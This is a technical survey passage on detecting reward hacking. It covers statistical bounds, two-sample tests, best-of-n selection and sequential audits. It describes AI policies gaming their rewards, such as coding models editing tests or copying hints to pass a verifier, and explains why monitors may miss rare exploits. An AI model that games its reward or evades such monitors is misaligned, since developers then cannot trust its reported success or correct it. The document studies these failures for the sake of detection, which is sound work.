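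5. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of $U$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and that of $w - 1$ is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and substituting this into step 3 gives the theorem.

In the coding example, policy B had a chi-squared divergence of 1.03. If a policy has shifted that far and $r$ is 0.8, the square-root term in the theorem is about 0.61. The theorem then guarantees an improvement in true reward only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.61 standard deviations. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the whole proxy shows that the proxy gain $\tilde G$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is 1.01 here. At that maximum, the theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.51 standard deviations.

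Liu and colleagues sharpen the result by finding the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy:

$$G \ge r\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}$$

This bound crosses zero at the same proxy gain, 0.61 in the example, and is higher everywhere else. At the ceiling it is 0.81 standard deviations. Some true reward attains this bound, so no higher one can be derived from $r$, the proxy gain and the chi-squared divergence alone.

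### Why the bound cannot show that a policy is hacking

If the bound is positive, the policy is not reward hacking, but a policy with a negative bound may be hacking or may have improved. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a policy improves on both rewards but no permitted policy can have a positive bound.

In one such case, with $r = 0.5$, the agent chooses between a good and a bad action in two-thirds of situations, and its choice makes no difference in the rest. The base policy picks the good action half the time. A policy that always picks it gains 0.82 standard deviations of true reward, yet the theorem allows for a loss of 0.60.

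The worst-case true reward is the sum of a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder. Reversing the sign of the remainder gives another possible true reward that has the same correlation with the proxy, but it can turn the policy's loss into a gain. With $r = 0.8$, a chi-squared divergence of 1.03 and a proxy gain of 0.3, the true gain could be anywhere from −0.34 to +0.82. To prove that true reward fell, the developer would need to see the proxy reward fall by more than 0.61 standard deviations. Successful training raises the proxy, so developers can never use this calculation to prove hacking in the policies they worry about.

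Even clearing a policy with the bound requires knowing $r$, which requires true rewards for a representative sample of the base policy's behavior. Liu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose $r$ when it is unknown. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return, 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose monitoring. At a chi-squared divergence of 1.03, a guarantee requires a proxy gain of 0.97 standard deviations with $r = 0.3$, close to the ceiling of 1.01, and 0.44 with $r = 0.9$.

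The estimate of the chi-squared divergence can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the classifier Laidlaw and colleagues used to estimate density ratios was trained for too few updates to be accurate. Underestimating the divergence makes a guarantee look stronger than it is.

For large shifts, the guarantee is practically unattainable. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, the chi-squared divergence is at least 22,000, and with $r = 0.8$ the proxy would have to gain 89 standard deviations for the guarantee to hold. The theorem has been more useful as a reason to penalize the chi-squared divergence during training, which Laidlaw and colleagues tested in simulated environments.

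### Occupancy measures and action distributions

The average difference in how two policies choose actions, taken over the states the optimized policy visits, is easier to estimate than the density ratio of their occupancy measures, but it gives no general guarantee about true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any *f*-divergence used to measure this difference, and any increasing penalty based on it, there is an environment where a policy's proxy gain exceeds the penalty while its true reward falls.

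Their environment has four states. In two of them, the proxy and true reward agree, which keeps the overall correlation positive. The other two are a good state, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and a bad state, where these values are reversed. The agent can move from the good state to the bad one but can't return.

Suppose the correlation is 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.99. In the good state, the base policy moves to the bad state with probability 1% at each step, and the optimized policy does so with probability 2%. The average KL divergence between their action distributions is only 0.0004 nats, but true reward falls by 0.10 standard deviations. If the discount factor is 0.999 and the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the average KL divergence drops to 0.00004 nats, but true reward still falls by 0.10 standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancy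 measures is about 0.03 in both cases.

The problem comes from averaging over steps. In a longer task, each small change in behavior has more steps over which to accumulate, and the average hides this. The discounted KL divergence summed over the run is about 0.039 nats in both versions.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that for a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, the action and occupancy divergences are equal if the whole response counts as one action. If each token counts as an action, the KL divergences are still equal when summed over tokens, because only one sequence of tokens can lead to any partial response. An agent that uses tools usually doesn't meet this condition, because a tool can return random results and different sequences of commands can leave a computer in the same state.

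### Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy

Developers who train chatbots usually monitor KL divergence rather than chi-squared divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can get an enormous proxy reward with a very small KL divergence from the base policy. This happens when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, meaning that the probability of extreme scores shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

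For example, suppose the base policy's probability of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for every $t$ above 1. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion outcomes and average 1,500. Now consider a policy that produces such outcomes 1% of the time but otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average proxy reward is higher than the base policy's by about 15, or 17 standard deviations, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats.

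A policy can get the same gain with much less KL divergence by seeking rarer and more extreme outcomes. If it produces scores above a million in 0.001% of outcomes, its average score rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. As the threshold $t$ rises, the share of extreme outcomes needed for this gain falls in proportion to $1/t$, while the log-ratio for each one grows only like $\log t$. Their product, which makes up most of the KL divergence, therefore approaches zero.

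The effect on true reward depends on how heavy its tail is. If true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero must have an average true reward close to the base policy's or below it. The extreme scores then come from errors in the proxy. This need not count as reward hacking under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, because true reward may not fall noticeably. But a developer still can't treat a rising proxy reward and a low KL divergence as evidence of improvement. Kwa and colleagues add that this is also true if the developer measures KL divergence between occupancy measures.

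Chi-squared divergence, by contrast, is about 100,000 for the first policy in the example and 100 million for the second. If the proxy has finite variance under the base policy, a proxy gain of $\tilde G$ standard deviations requires a chi-squared divergence of at least $\tilde G^2$. But this bound applies to the exact distributions, and a sample of 1,000 outcomes from the second policy would probably contain none of the extreme ones.

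Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. A search for high-scoring text found sequences so improbable that producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search didn't cover all possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails, but it found no way to raise the average reward substantially with a small KL divergence.

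Even where heavy-tailed errors exist, training may not find the policies in the proof, which are only one family of high-scoring policies. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, rules those policies out because no outcome can score above the bound. Policies can still exploit a bounded reward, but they have to do it often to gain much.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of true reward, and they suggest that dependence between the two may explain why optimizing against light-tailed reward models still goes wrong.

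### Choosing the best of *n* responses

Developers can also optimize against a proxy without training a new policy. In best-of-$n$ selection, they sample $n$ responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This method limits how large the density ratio can get.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the selected response. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores lower. If no two responses tie, the method selects $y$ exactly when all $n$ samples score no higher than $y$ but not all score lower:

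$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The right-hand side factors into $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = F(y) - F^-(y)$ and a sum of $n$ terms, each at most 1. Selection therefore makes any response at most $n$ times as probable as it was under the reference model, and a response that the reference model never produces still has probability zero. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for $n = 16$.

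The ratio limit restricts what an out-of-distribution score can detect. If an alarm goes off for 0.1% of reference responses, it can go off for at most 1.6% of responses chosen by best-of-16. The same limit applies to improvements. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that selection helps only if the reference model already gives good responses a non-negligible probability.

Reward hacking can still happen within these limits. Suppose half of a coding model's attempts fail, 49% are genuine solutions and 1% edit the tests. A reward model scores these outcomes 0, 1 and 1.1, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.98. The table shows what happens as $n$ grows, with changes measured in standard deviations of true reward under the reference model.

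| $n$ | Share of selected attempts with edited tests | True reward | Change guaranteed by the theorem | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.93 | +0.77 | +0.87 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.85 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.53 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.37 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

True reward rises at first, because selection mostly removes failed attempts, and peaks at $n = 6$. After that, increasing $n$ mainly raises the chance that one of the samples contains edited tests, and from $n = 71$ true reward is below the reference model's. The lower bound is almost exact here for large $n$, because most of the proxy's error is on the attempts that selection favors.

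*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) finds the same pattern more generally. It bounds how far best-of-*n* falls short of a good comparison policy by a sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly like $1/n$, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows like $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses.

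The growing term again follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. A policy's average reward-model error is at most the square root of the product of its average density ratio and $\varepsilon^2$, and for best-of-*n* that ratio is at most $n$. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows at about this rate, so the term is not just a weakness of the proof.

### Two worlds with the same data

The lower bound no longer applies when the optimized policy produces outcomes that the reference never produces. Comparing two hypothetical worlds shows that neither a better theorem nor a more sensitive test could provide one in this case.

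Both worlds have the same environment, reference policy and proxy reward, and the same true reward for every outcome the reference policy can produce. They differ only in the true reward of some novel outcomes that the optimized policy learns to produce. In world 1, these outcomes are as good as their proxy scores suggest. In world 2, they are bad enough that the optimized policy's average true reward falls below the reference policy's.

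Training uses only the proxy reward, so it produces the same distribution of optimized policies in both worlds. The distribution of reference samples is therefore the same in both worlds, and so is the distribution of optimized samples. A shift test uses only these samples and possibly their proxy scores, so it raises an alarm with the same probability in both worlds. A test that detects the hacking in world 2 with 95% probability therefore has a 95% false alarm rate in world 1.

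Labeling the reference sample with true rewards can't distinguish the two worlds, because the labels and the correlation $r$ are the same in both. Labels do help when the optimized policy stays within the reference's support, because the analyst can then weight the labeled outcomes by their density ratios to estimate the policy's true reward directly. This works in the best-of-100 example, although the effective sample size is only about 2.5% of the reference sample. It doesn't work for novel outcomes, because the reference sample has no labeled examples of them to reweight.

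Shift tests can still be useful, because the argument compares two particular worlds, and one may be much more plausible than the other. If policies that hack tend to shift outcomes further from the demonstrations than policies that improve true reward, an alarm is evidence of hacking. Experiments are needed to test whether they do, and the answer may vary by task.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a closely related result for RL with verifiable rewards, where a program called a verifier accepts or rejects each response. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response but may also accept some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Their monitor sees the full training record:

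- the prompts, the sampled responses and the verifier's labels;
- the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, along with anything computed from them.

A monitor that uses the training record receives no information about correctness beyond the verifier's labels. The paper's Proposition 4.1 compares a case where every accepted response is correct with one where the policy sometimes produces hacks. The prompts, verifier, starting model and training algorithm are the same in both cases, so the training record has the same distribution, and any monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

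This record is enough to run a shift test against the model before RL, so the proposition covers such a test. The proposition is also stronger than the two-worlds argument in that the hacks can be responses the starting model already produced, since nobody has certified those responses as correct. If the record also included human demonstrations known to be correct, the demonstrated responses could not be wrong, but novel responses would remain ambiguous.

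The proposition means that no monitor works for every possible assignment of correct and incorrect labels. A monitor programmed to treat edited tests as cheating gives the same verdict in both cases, and it is right in the case where editing tests is cheating. Its advantage comes from outside knowledge about the task. The correlation $r$ in the lower bound is also outside knowledge, so a guarantee based on it is compatible with the proposition.

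Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which show whether individual accepted responses are correct. They trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right final digits and wrong earlier ones, so copying it earned the reward. After ordinary RL, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits of a quarter of the accepted responses guided training, 95.2% of test responses were correct.

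An out-of-distribution score would probably have missed this exploit, because hacks made up 30% of the examples used to fine-tune the model before RL. If the model reproduced that share, copying the hint became only about three times as common during RL.

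## How many samples it takes to notice an exploit

The bounds in the previous section treat both distributions as known, but a developer only has samples from them. Suppose a policy uses an exploit in a share $\varepsilon$ of its outcomes, the reference never does, and the policy's remaining outcomes follow the reference distribution. The question is how many outcomes a test needs for an 80% chance of raising an alarm (80% power) at a 5% false-alarm rate.

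### An exploit in 1% of outcomes

If $\varepsilon$ = 1%, a classifier that recognizes the exploit perfectly and labels everything else "reference" correctly labels every reference outcome and 1% of the optimized ones. With equal numbers of each, its average accuracy is 50.5%, the highest any classifier can reach.

A test that compares this accuracy with the normal threshold needs about 31,000 held-out outcomes, half from each sample:

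1. If every label were a coin flip, the number of correct labels would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{31{,}000}/2$, or 88. The test raises an alarm at 1.645 standard deviations above half, which takes 145 extra correct labels.
2. The classifier gets exactly half the labels right, plus one more for each exploit. The 15,500 optimized outcomes contain 155 exploits on average, with a standard deviation of about 12.
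3. The chance of at least 145 exploits is therefore about 80%.

Counting the outcomes that the classifier marks as exploits takes far less data. If the two samples were the same size and came from the same distribution, each marked outcome would be equally likely to come from either one. The probability that all marked outcomes come from the optimized sample would be 6.3% for four outcomes and 1/32, or 3.1%, for five. The test therefore needs five exploits to get below 5%. About 670 optimized outcomes have an 80% chance of containing at least five, and an equal number of reference outcomes brings the total to about 1,340.

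Both tests use the same classifier, but they allow for different amounts of noise. The accuracy test's normal threshold allows for as much noise as a coin flip on each of the 31,000 outcomes would produce. But the classifier labels every ordinary outcome "reference", so without exploits its accuracy on equal halves would be exactly 50%. The test's real false-alarm rate is therefore far below 5%, which reduces its power.

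In other setups the noise is real, and the accuracy test needs even more samples. If the held-out set is drawn at random, the number of reference outcomes in it varies by chance, and the requirement doubles to about 62,000. If the classifier guesses at random on ordinary outcomes, its average accuracy falls to 50.25%, and the test needs about 247,000.

| Share of optimized outcomes with the exploit | Accuracy test, equal halves | Counting test |
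|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 130 |
| 1% | 31,000 | 1,340 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 million | 13,400 |

When an exploit becomes ten times rarer, the counting test needs about ten times as much data and the accuracy test up to a hundred times as much.

Hediger and colleagues avoid most of this loss by estimating the noise from the error rate in each class, and they show that the resulting test is at least as powerful as one based on overall accuracy. In this example it would raise an alarm after three marked outcomes, so about 860 outcomes would be enough. But its normal approximation is poor for such small counts. Even if the distributions were the same, three marked outcomes would all come from the optimized sample one time in eight, so an exact count is safer.

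A developer who already knows that the reference policy never uses the exploit needs to see it only once, and 161 optimized outcomes have an 80% chance of containing it. The density-ratio test of Cai and colleagues would also detect a single exploit if its probabilities were exact, because the exploit's ratio would be infinite, but probabilities estimated from a finite sample can't justify that much confidence.

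Testing with classifier accuracy wastes less data on some problems. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas (2016) studied two normal distributions with different means and found that the power of a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy improves at the best possible rate, though it may be worse than the best test's by a small constant factor. Every outcome in that problem provides a little evidence, whereas a rare exploit concentrates the evidence in a few outcomes. The accuracy test then needs 23 times as much data as counting at an exploit rate of 1%, and about 210 times as much at 0.1%.

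### Finding the exploit region

The figure of 1,340 applies only if the classifier can already recognize the exploit. If the analyst sets aside an equal amount of data to train it, the total rises to about 2,700, and the training half contains only about seven exploits. Seven examples may be enough if every exploit contains a command that appears nowhere else, but probably not if the exploit looks like ordinary code with one wrong assumption.

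An analyst can also search a fixed list of features, such as whether the code changes a test file. With 1,000 yes-or-no features, dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among them means that one feature must be present in 15 optimized outcomes and no reference outcomes, which takes about 3,600 outcomes in total. With a million features, the requirement rises to 25 optimized outcomes, or about 5,800 in total. A list a thousand times longer therefore needs less than twice as many outcomes, as long as some feature on it matches the exploit. A neural network searches a much larger set of patterns that nobody has listed, and this calculation doesn't show how many examples it needs.

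A simulation by Hediger and colleagues shows that two-sample tests can miss a difference even with hundreds of points per sample. Each sample had 300 points with 200 coordinates. They replaced a share of one sample with points in which 20 coordinates followed a binomial distribution instead of a normal one with the same mean and variance. No test had any power until the replaced points made up half of the sample. Even when they made up all of it, the best test detected the difference only about 40% of the time. When all 200 coordinates changed in the replaced points, the random-forest tests had very high power, but the kernel tests still didn't detect the difference.

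Security monitoring has a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML 2026, tests whole batches of incoming prompts in which ordinary traffic heavily dilutes the attacks. The test searches the model's internal activations for the features that carry the signal, and it needs only an attack-free reference sample. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. So if a standard test fails to detect a diluted signal, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

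### Outcomes with many features

Kernel tests miss rare exploits because the MMD shrinks with the exploits' share of outcomes. If a share $\varepsilon$ of optimized outcomes are exploits and the rest match the reference, the average of any function shifts by $\varepsilon$ times the difference between its averages on exploits and on reference outcomes. The squared MMD is therefore $\varepsilon^2$ times what it would be if every optimized outcome were an exploit, or one ten-thousandth for a 1% exploit. With a fixed kernel, the number of samples needed grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for accuracy.

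Adding irrelevant features makes an exploit harder to detect. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas et al., 2014) compares two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate, then adds coordinates with no difference. The MMD test loses power as the number of coordinates $d$ grows, for every kernel width tested, even though the KL divergence stays at 0.5 and the problem is no harder by that measure.

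For a Gaussian kernel with the usual choice of width, the median distance between points, they derive the approximation

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}{\sigma^2 (d+2)\, e}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each coordinate. With a difference of 1 and a variance of 1, the squared MMD is about 0.0036 for 100 coordinates and 0.000037 for 10,000. This decline of about $1/d$ is the best case, and a kernel that is too narrow makes the decline exponential. The median rule can itself produce an exponential decline, as it does for Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel.

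Kernel tests can lose power in high dimensions, though many people had believed they cope well. Reddi and colleagues trace this belief partly to a known result that the error in estimating the MMD does not depend on dimension. But an accurate estimate doesn't help much if the true MMD is almost zero. They also trace the belief to the choice of examples, such as an earlier experiment in which power barely fell because the means differed in every coordinate, so each added coordinate brought new evidence.

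The same distinction probably explains why Gao and colleagues found MMD tests powerful on language models. Compressing or watermarking a model changes token probabilities throughout a response, while an exploit may change one line of a long program. Reddi and colleagues do not claim to settle the general question. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described the behavior of these tests in high dimensions as largely unexplored.

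### Few demonstrations and many rollouts

A developer with few human demonstrations can still generate almost unlimited rollouts (recorded runs of the policy), but adding more rollouts can make an ordinary C2ST worse. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, held one sample at 100 observations and enlarged the other. They used synthetic graphs that differ in the links around a small group of nodes, and real networks of Bitcoin transactions, some labeled suspicious. The table shows the power of three tests at the 5% level.

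| Data | Size of larger sample | Plain C2ST | MMD | Block-wise C2ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs | 200 | 11.2% | 13.6% | 71.5% |
| Synthetic graphs | 9,900 | 0.1% | 21.4% | 99.2% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 400 | 16.0% | 29.7% | 44.4% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 9,900 | 1.6% | 38.8% | 91.2% |

The plain classifier two-sample test (C2ST) fails because its classifier favors the larger class. Giving the smaller class more weight in training raised power at 9,900 samples to 62% on the synthetic graphs and 39% on the Bitcoin data.

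The block-wise method does better by splitting the larger sample's training data into blocks the size of the smaller sample's. It trains one classifier on each block together with the smaller sample's training data, tests every classifier on the same held-out outcomes, and combines the p-values with a rule that allows for their dependence. It then swaps the training and held-out halves and repeats. With 100 and 9,900 observations, this requires training 198 classifiers, so for large networks Zhou and Yu train most of the network once per half and refit only the last layer. False-alarm rates at this imbalance were 6.7% on the synthetic graphs and 4.5% on the Bitcoin data.

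These results do not directly apply to a rare exploit. In the experiments, the entire smaller sample came from a different population than the larger sample. With reward hacking, the demonstrations would be the smaller sample, and the exploit would appear in 1% of the larger one.

No method can make up for having too few demonstrations. Suppose the policy uses a trick in 1% of its rollouts. If people used it equally often, 100 demonstrations would still contain no example with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. So 100 demonstrations without the trick can't show at the 5% level that the policy uses it more often than people do, however many rollouts the developer collects. That takes at least 299 demonstrations. With fewer, the developer has to rely on outside knowledge, such as a rule that people doing the task never edit the tests.

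### Checking repeatedly during training

A team that monitors training will want to run its test many times. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one, and 100 have a 99.4% chance. If each test reuses data from earlier ones, the results are correlated, and the chance of at least one false alarm still rises with the number of tests, but more slowly.

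The team could divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among a planned number of checks. For 1,000 checks, each counting test would need 15 exploits instead of five. A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however many checks the team runs, so the team can check after every batch and stop whenever it likes.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a sequential test based on betting. For each prompt, both the baseline model and the current model write a response, and an automatic scorer rates each response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on how the two scores will differ:

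$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\tau}}$$

Here $W_t$ is the wealth after prompt $t$, and $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the baseline's and the current model's scores. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network with outputs between −1/2 and 1/2, trained only on earlier prompts. The tolerance $\tau$ is zero if the test should detect any change.

If the scores have the same distribution, no bet makes money on average, so expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The test raises an alarm at 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

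Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by further fine-tuning and saved ten checkpoints of each. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it detected more distant ones with fewer samples. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples.

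A test with zero tolerance would eventually raise an alarm in any successful training run. Richter and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the distance between two versions of the model that the developer already accepts. For instance, changing Llama 3's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038 on their measure. With this tolerance, the test still detected all five models they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. They also tested one of those models at two higher tolerances that should have allowed its shift, and 3 of 24 tests raised an alarm, which could be chance.

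A second experiment compared Llama 3's translations with those of a better translation model, with the tolerance set at 0.0072, the size of the shift caused by adding examples to the prompt. The test raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples, although the change was an improvement, because the tolerance limits the size of a shift regardless of its direction. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts (2021)* proposes a one-sided alternative that gives each observation an outlier score and tests whether the new sample is substantially worse than the reference, rather than whether the two are equal. This method could still count a new and better solution as an outlier.

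A tolerance can also keep the test from detecting a rare exploit. Suppose the scorer recognizes exploits perfectly and they appear in 1% of the current model's responses. Each exploit can at most double the bettor's wealth, so with zero tolerance, wealth needs at least five exploits to pass 20, as in the counting test. The natural logarithm of wealth then grows by at most 0.0069 per prompt on average. A tolerance of 0.0038 removes more than half of this growth, and 0.0072 removes all of it. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors.

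Exploits that emerge late in training are harder to detect because the bettor's wealth can shrink before they appear. If the bettor makes no bets while the model's behavior is unchanged, a tolerance of 0.0038 reduces wealth by a factor of about four million over 4,000 prompts, and later bets must win all of this back. To limit this loss, a developer can start a new test at intervals, as long as the false-alarm rates of all the tests add up to no more than 5%.

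### Estimating exploit rates while they are still low

A developer might want to detect that an exploit is becoming more likely before it appears in any sample. Counting exploits is of limited use for this, because 10,000 attempts without one rule out only rates above about 0.03%, and a rarer exploit could still appear many times in a training run that generates millions of attempts. The research group EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which deliberately generates exploits and corrects for how unlikely the model was to produce them.

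The group fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20b on coding problems whose checkers had known flaws, then tested it on other kinds of flaws. A second copy of the model, trained to exploit the test problems, supplied the first few words of its reasoning. The original model continued from these words, and the group estimated its exploit rate as

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i \, \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

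where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ was an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and second models give to the opening words $y_i$. The group also measured the true rate by letting the model attempt the problems without help, up to 64 times each.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
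| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the early checkpoints, the estimates were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too low. They came close to the true rate only once exploits were common enough to count directly. By then some estimates exceeded 100%, which is possible because the weights $p/q$ have no upper limit.

The formula is correct on average over all possible samples, but most of that average can come from openings that the second model almost never writes. EleutherAI's second model usually began by reasoning about how to cheat. In the original model, 62.5% of the exploits at checkpoint 15 came with no such reasoning and seemed to be accidents of ordinary problem-solving. At that checkpoint, the method was therefore mostly sampling deliberate cheating, although most exploits seemed accidental. By checkpoint 44, the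 share without such reasoning had fallen to 16.7%.

The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. Using only the first few checkpoints, the group ranked all six cases where the exploit rate later passed 10% above all ten where it didn't, an AUROC of 100%. But eight of those ten came from models that had never trained on exploits, which makes them easy to tell apart. All the models also learned by supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. The method needs examples of an exploit to train the second model, so it can only track kinds of cheating that are already known.

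## Experiments in simulated environments

In a simulator, researchers define both the proxy and the true reward, so they can train a policy on the proxy and check whether a detector's alarm coincides with a fall in true reward. Some experiments test whether a detector can identify the bad policies in a set of trained ones. In others, researchers penalize distance from accepted behavior during training and then measure true reward.

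### The Polynomaly benchmark

Pan and colleagues ran the first direct test. They trained neural networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards, in simulators of traffic, COVID response and blood glucose control, and in an Atari game. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly. Sudden falls are hard to predict from the results of smaller networks, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly.

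The detector receives a trusted policy and a collection of unknown policies, and must identify the problematic ones. To create the ground-truth labels, one author compared the policies' true rewards, averaged over 5 to 32 rollouts, and classified each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The benchmark excludes the ambiguous policies, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The labels also depend on how the policies compare with one another, so a problematic policy does not necessarily have a lower true reward than the trusted one.

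The detectors measure how differently the two policies choose actions:

1. Run the unknown policy, 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the COVID simulator.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, or every step in the COVID simulator, compute the probabilities that each policy gives to the available actions in the state the unknown policy has reached.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
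4. Combine the distances into one score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

For step 3, Pan and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \mathrm{Hellinger} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two policies' action probabilities, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. Suppose the trusted policy keeps COVID restrictions unchanged with probability 90% and tightens them with probability 10%, while the unknown policy does the reverse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.40, out of a maximum of 1. Because both measures have a maximum, a single extreme disagreement can't dominate the mean as it can with chi-squared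 divergence.

The table gives the AUROC for each task, which is the percentage of problematic-acceptable policy pairs in which the problematic policy gets the higher score. A random score would average 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, one goal has the wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
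| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, one goal has the wrong weight | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID response, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. Both mean distances are close to chance on the task where policies learn to block the on-ramp, although the exploit is obvious to anyone watching. One possible reason is that the trusted policy for this task is a network with only four hidden units, and larger networks that merge properly may still drive quite differently from it.

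In the COVID task, the range works much better than the mean. Pan and colleagues observed that the larger policy tightens restrictions earlier than the smaller one. If the policies disagree sharply on only a few days, the range would capture the disagreement, but averaging over a 200-day rollout would dilute it. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### What so few policies can show

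The tasks have between 21 and 112 pairs of policies, so chance could account for many of these results. An AUROC of 81.0% on the first task means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly, and random scores would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Random scores would reach 88.9% on the bottleneck task about 3% of the time, and 88.1% on the COVID task about 1% of the time. But the table has 15 results, and if they were independent, random scores would produce at least one as extreme as the COVID result about 15% of the time.

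The result is clearer when the tasks are combined. The mean Hellinger distance orders 175 of 265 pairs correctly, or 66%. Random scores would do this well only about 2% of the time. The range orders 71% correctly, which random scores would achieve less than 1% of the time. Both probabilities assume that the policies are independent. The distance between action choices seems to contain some information about which policies are problematic, but the benchmark is too small to show which distance is best or how well any of them would work on a new task.

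A developer also can't use AUROC to decide how large a distance should trigger an alarm. Pan and colleagues also report the F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. They give the highest score that any threshold achieves, which requires using the labels to choose the threshold. In 5 of the 15 results, this score equals the score for flagging every policy. On the first task, for example, 7 of 10 policies are problematic, and all three detectors score 0.824, the same as flagging all ten.

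### Penalizing the distance during training

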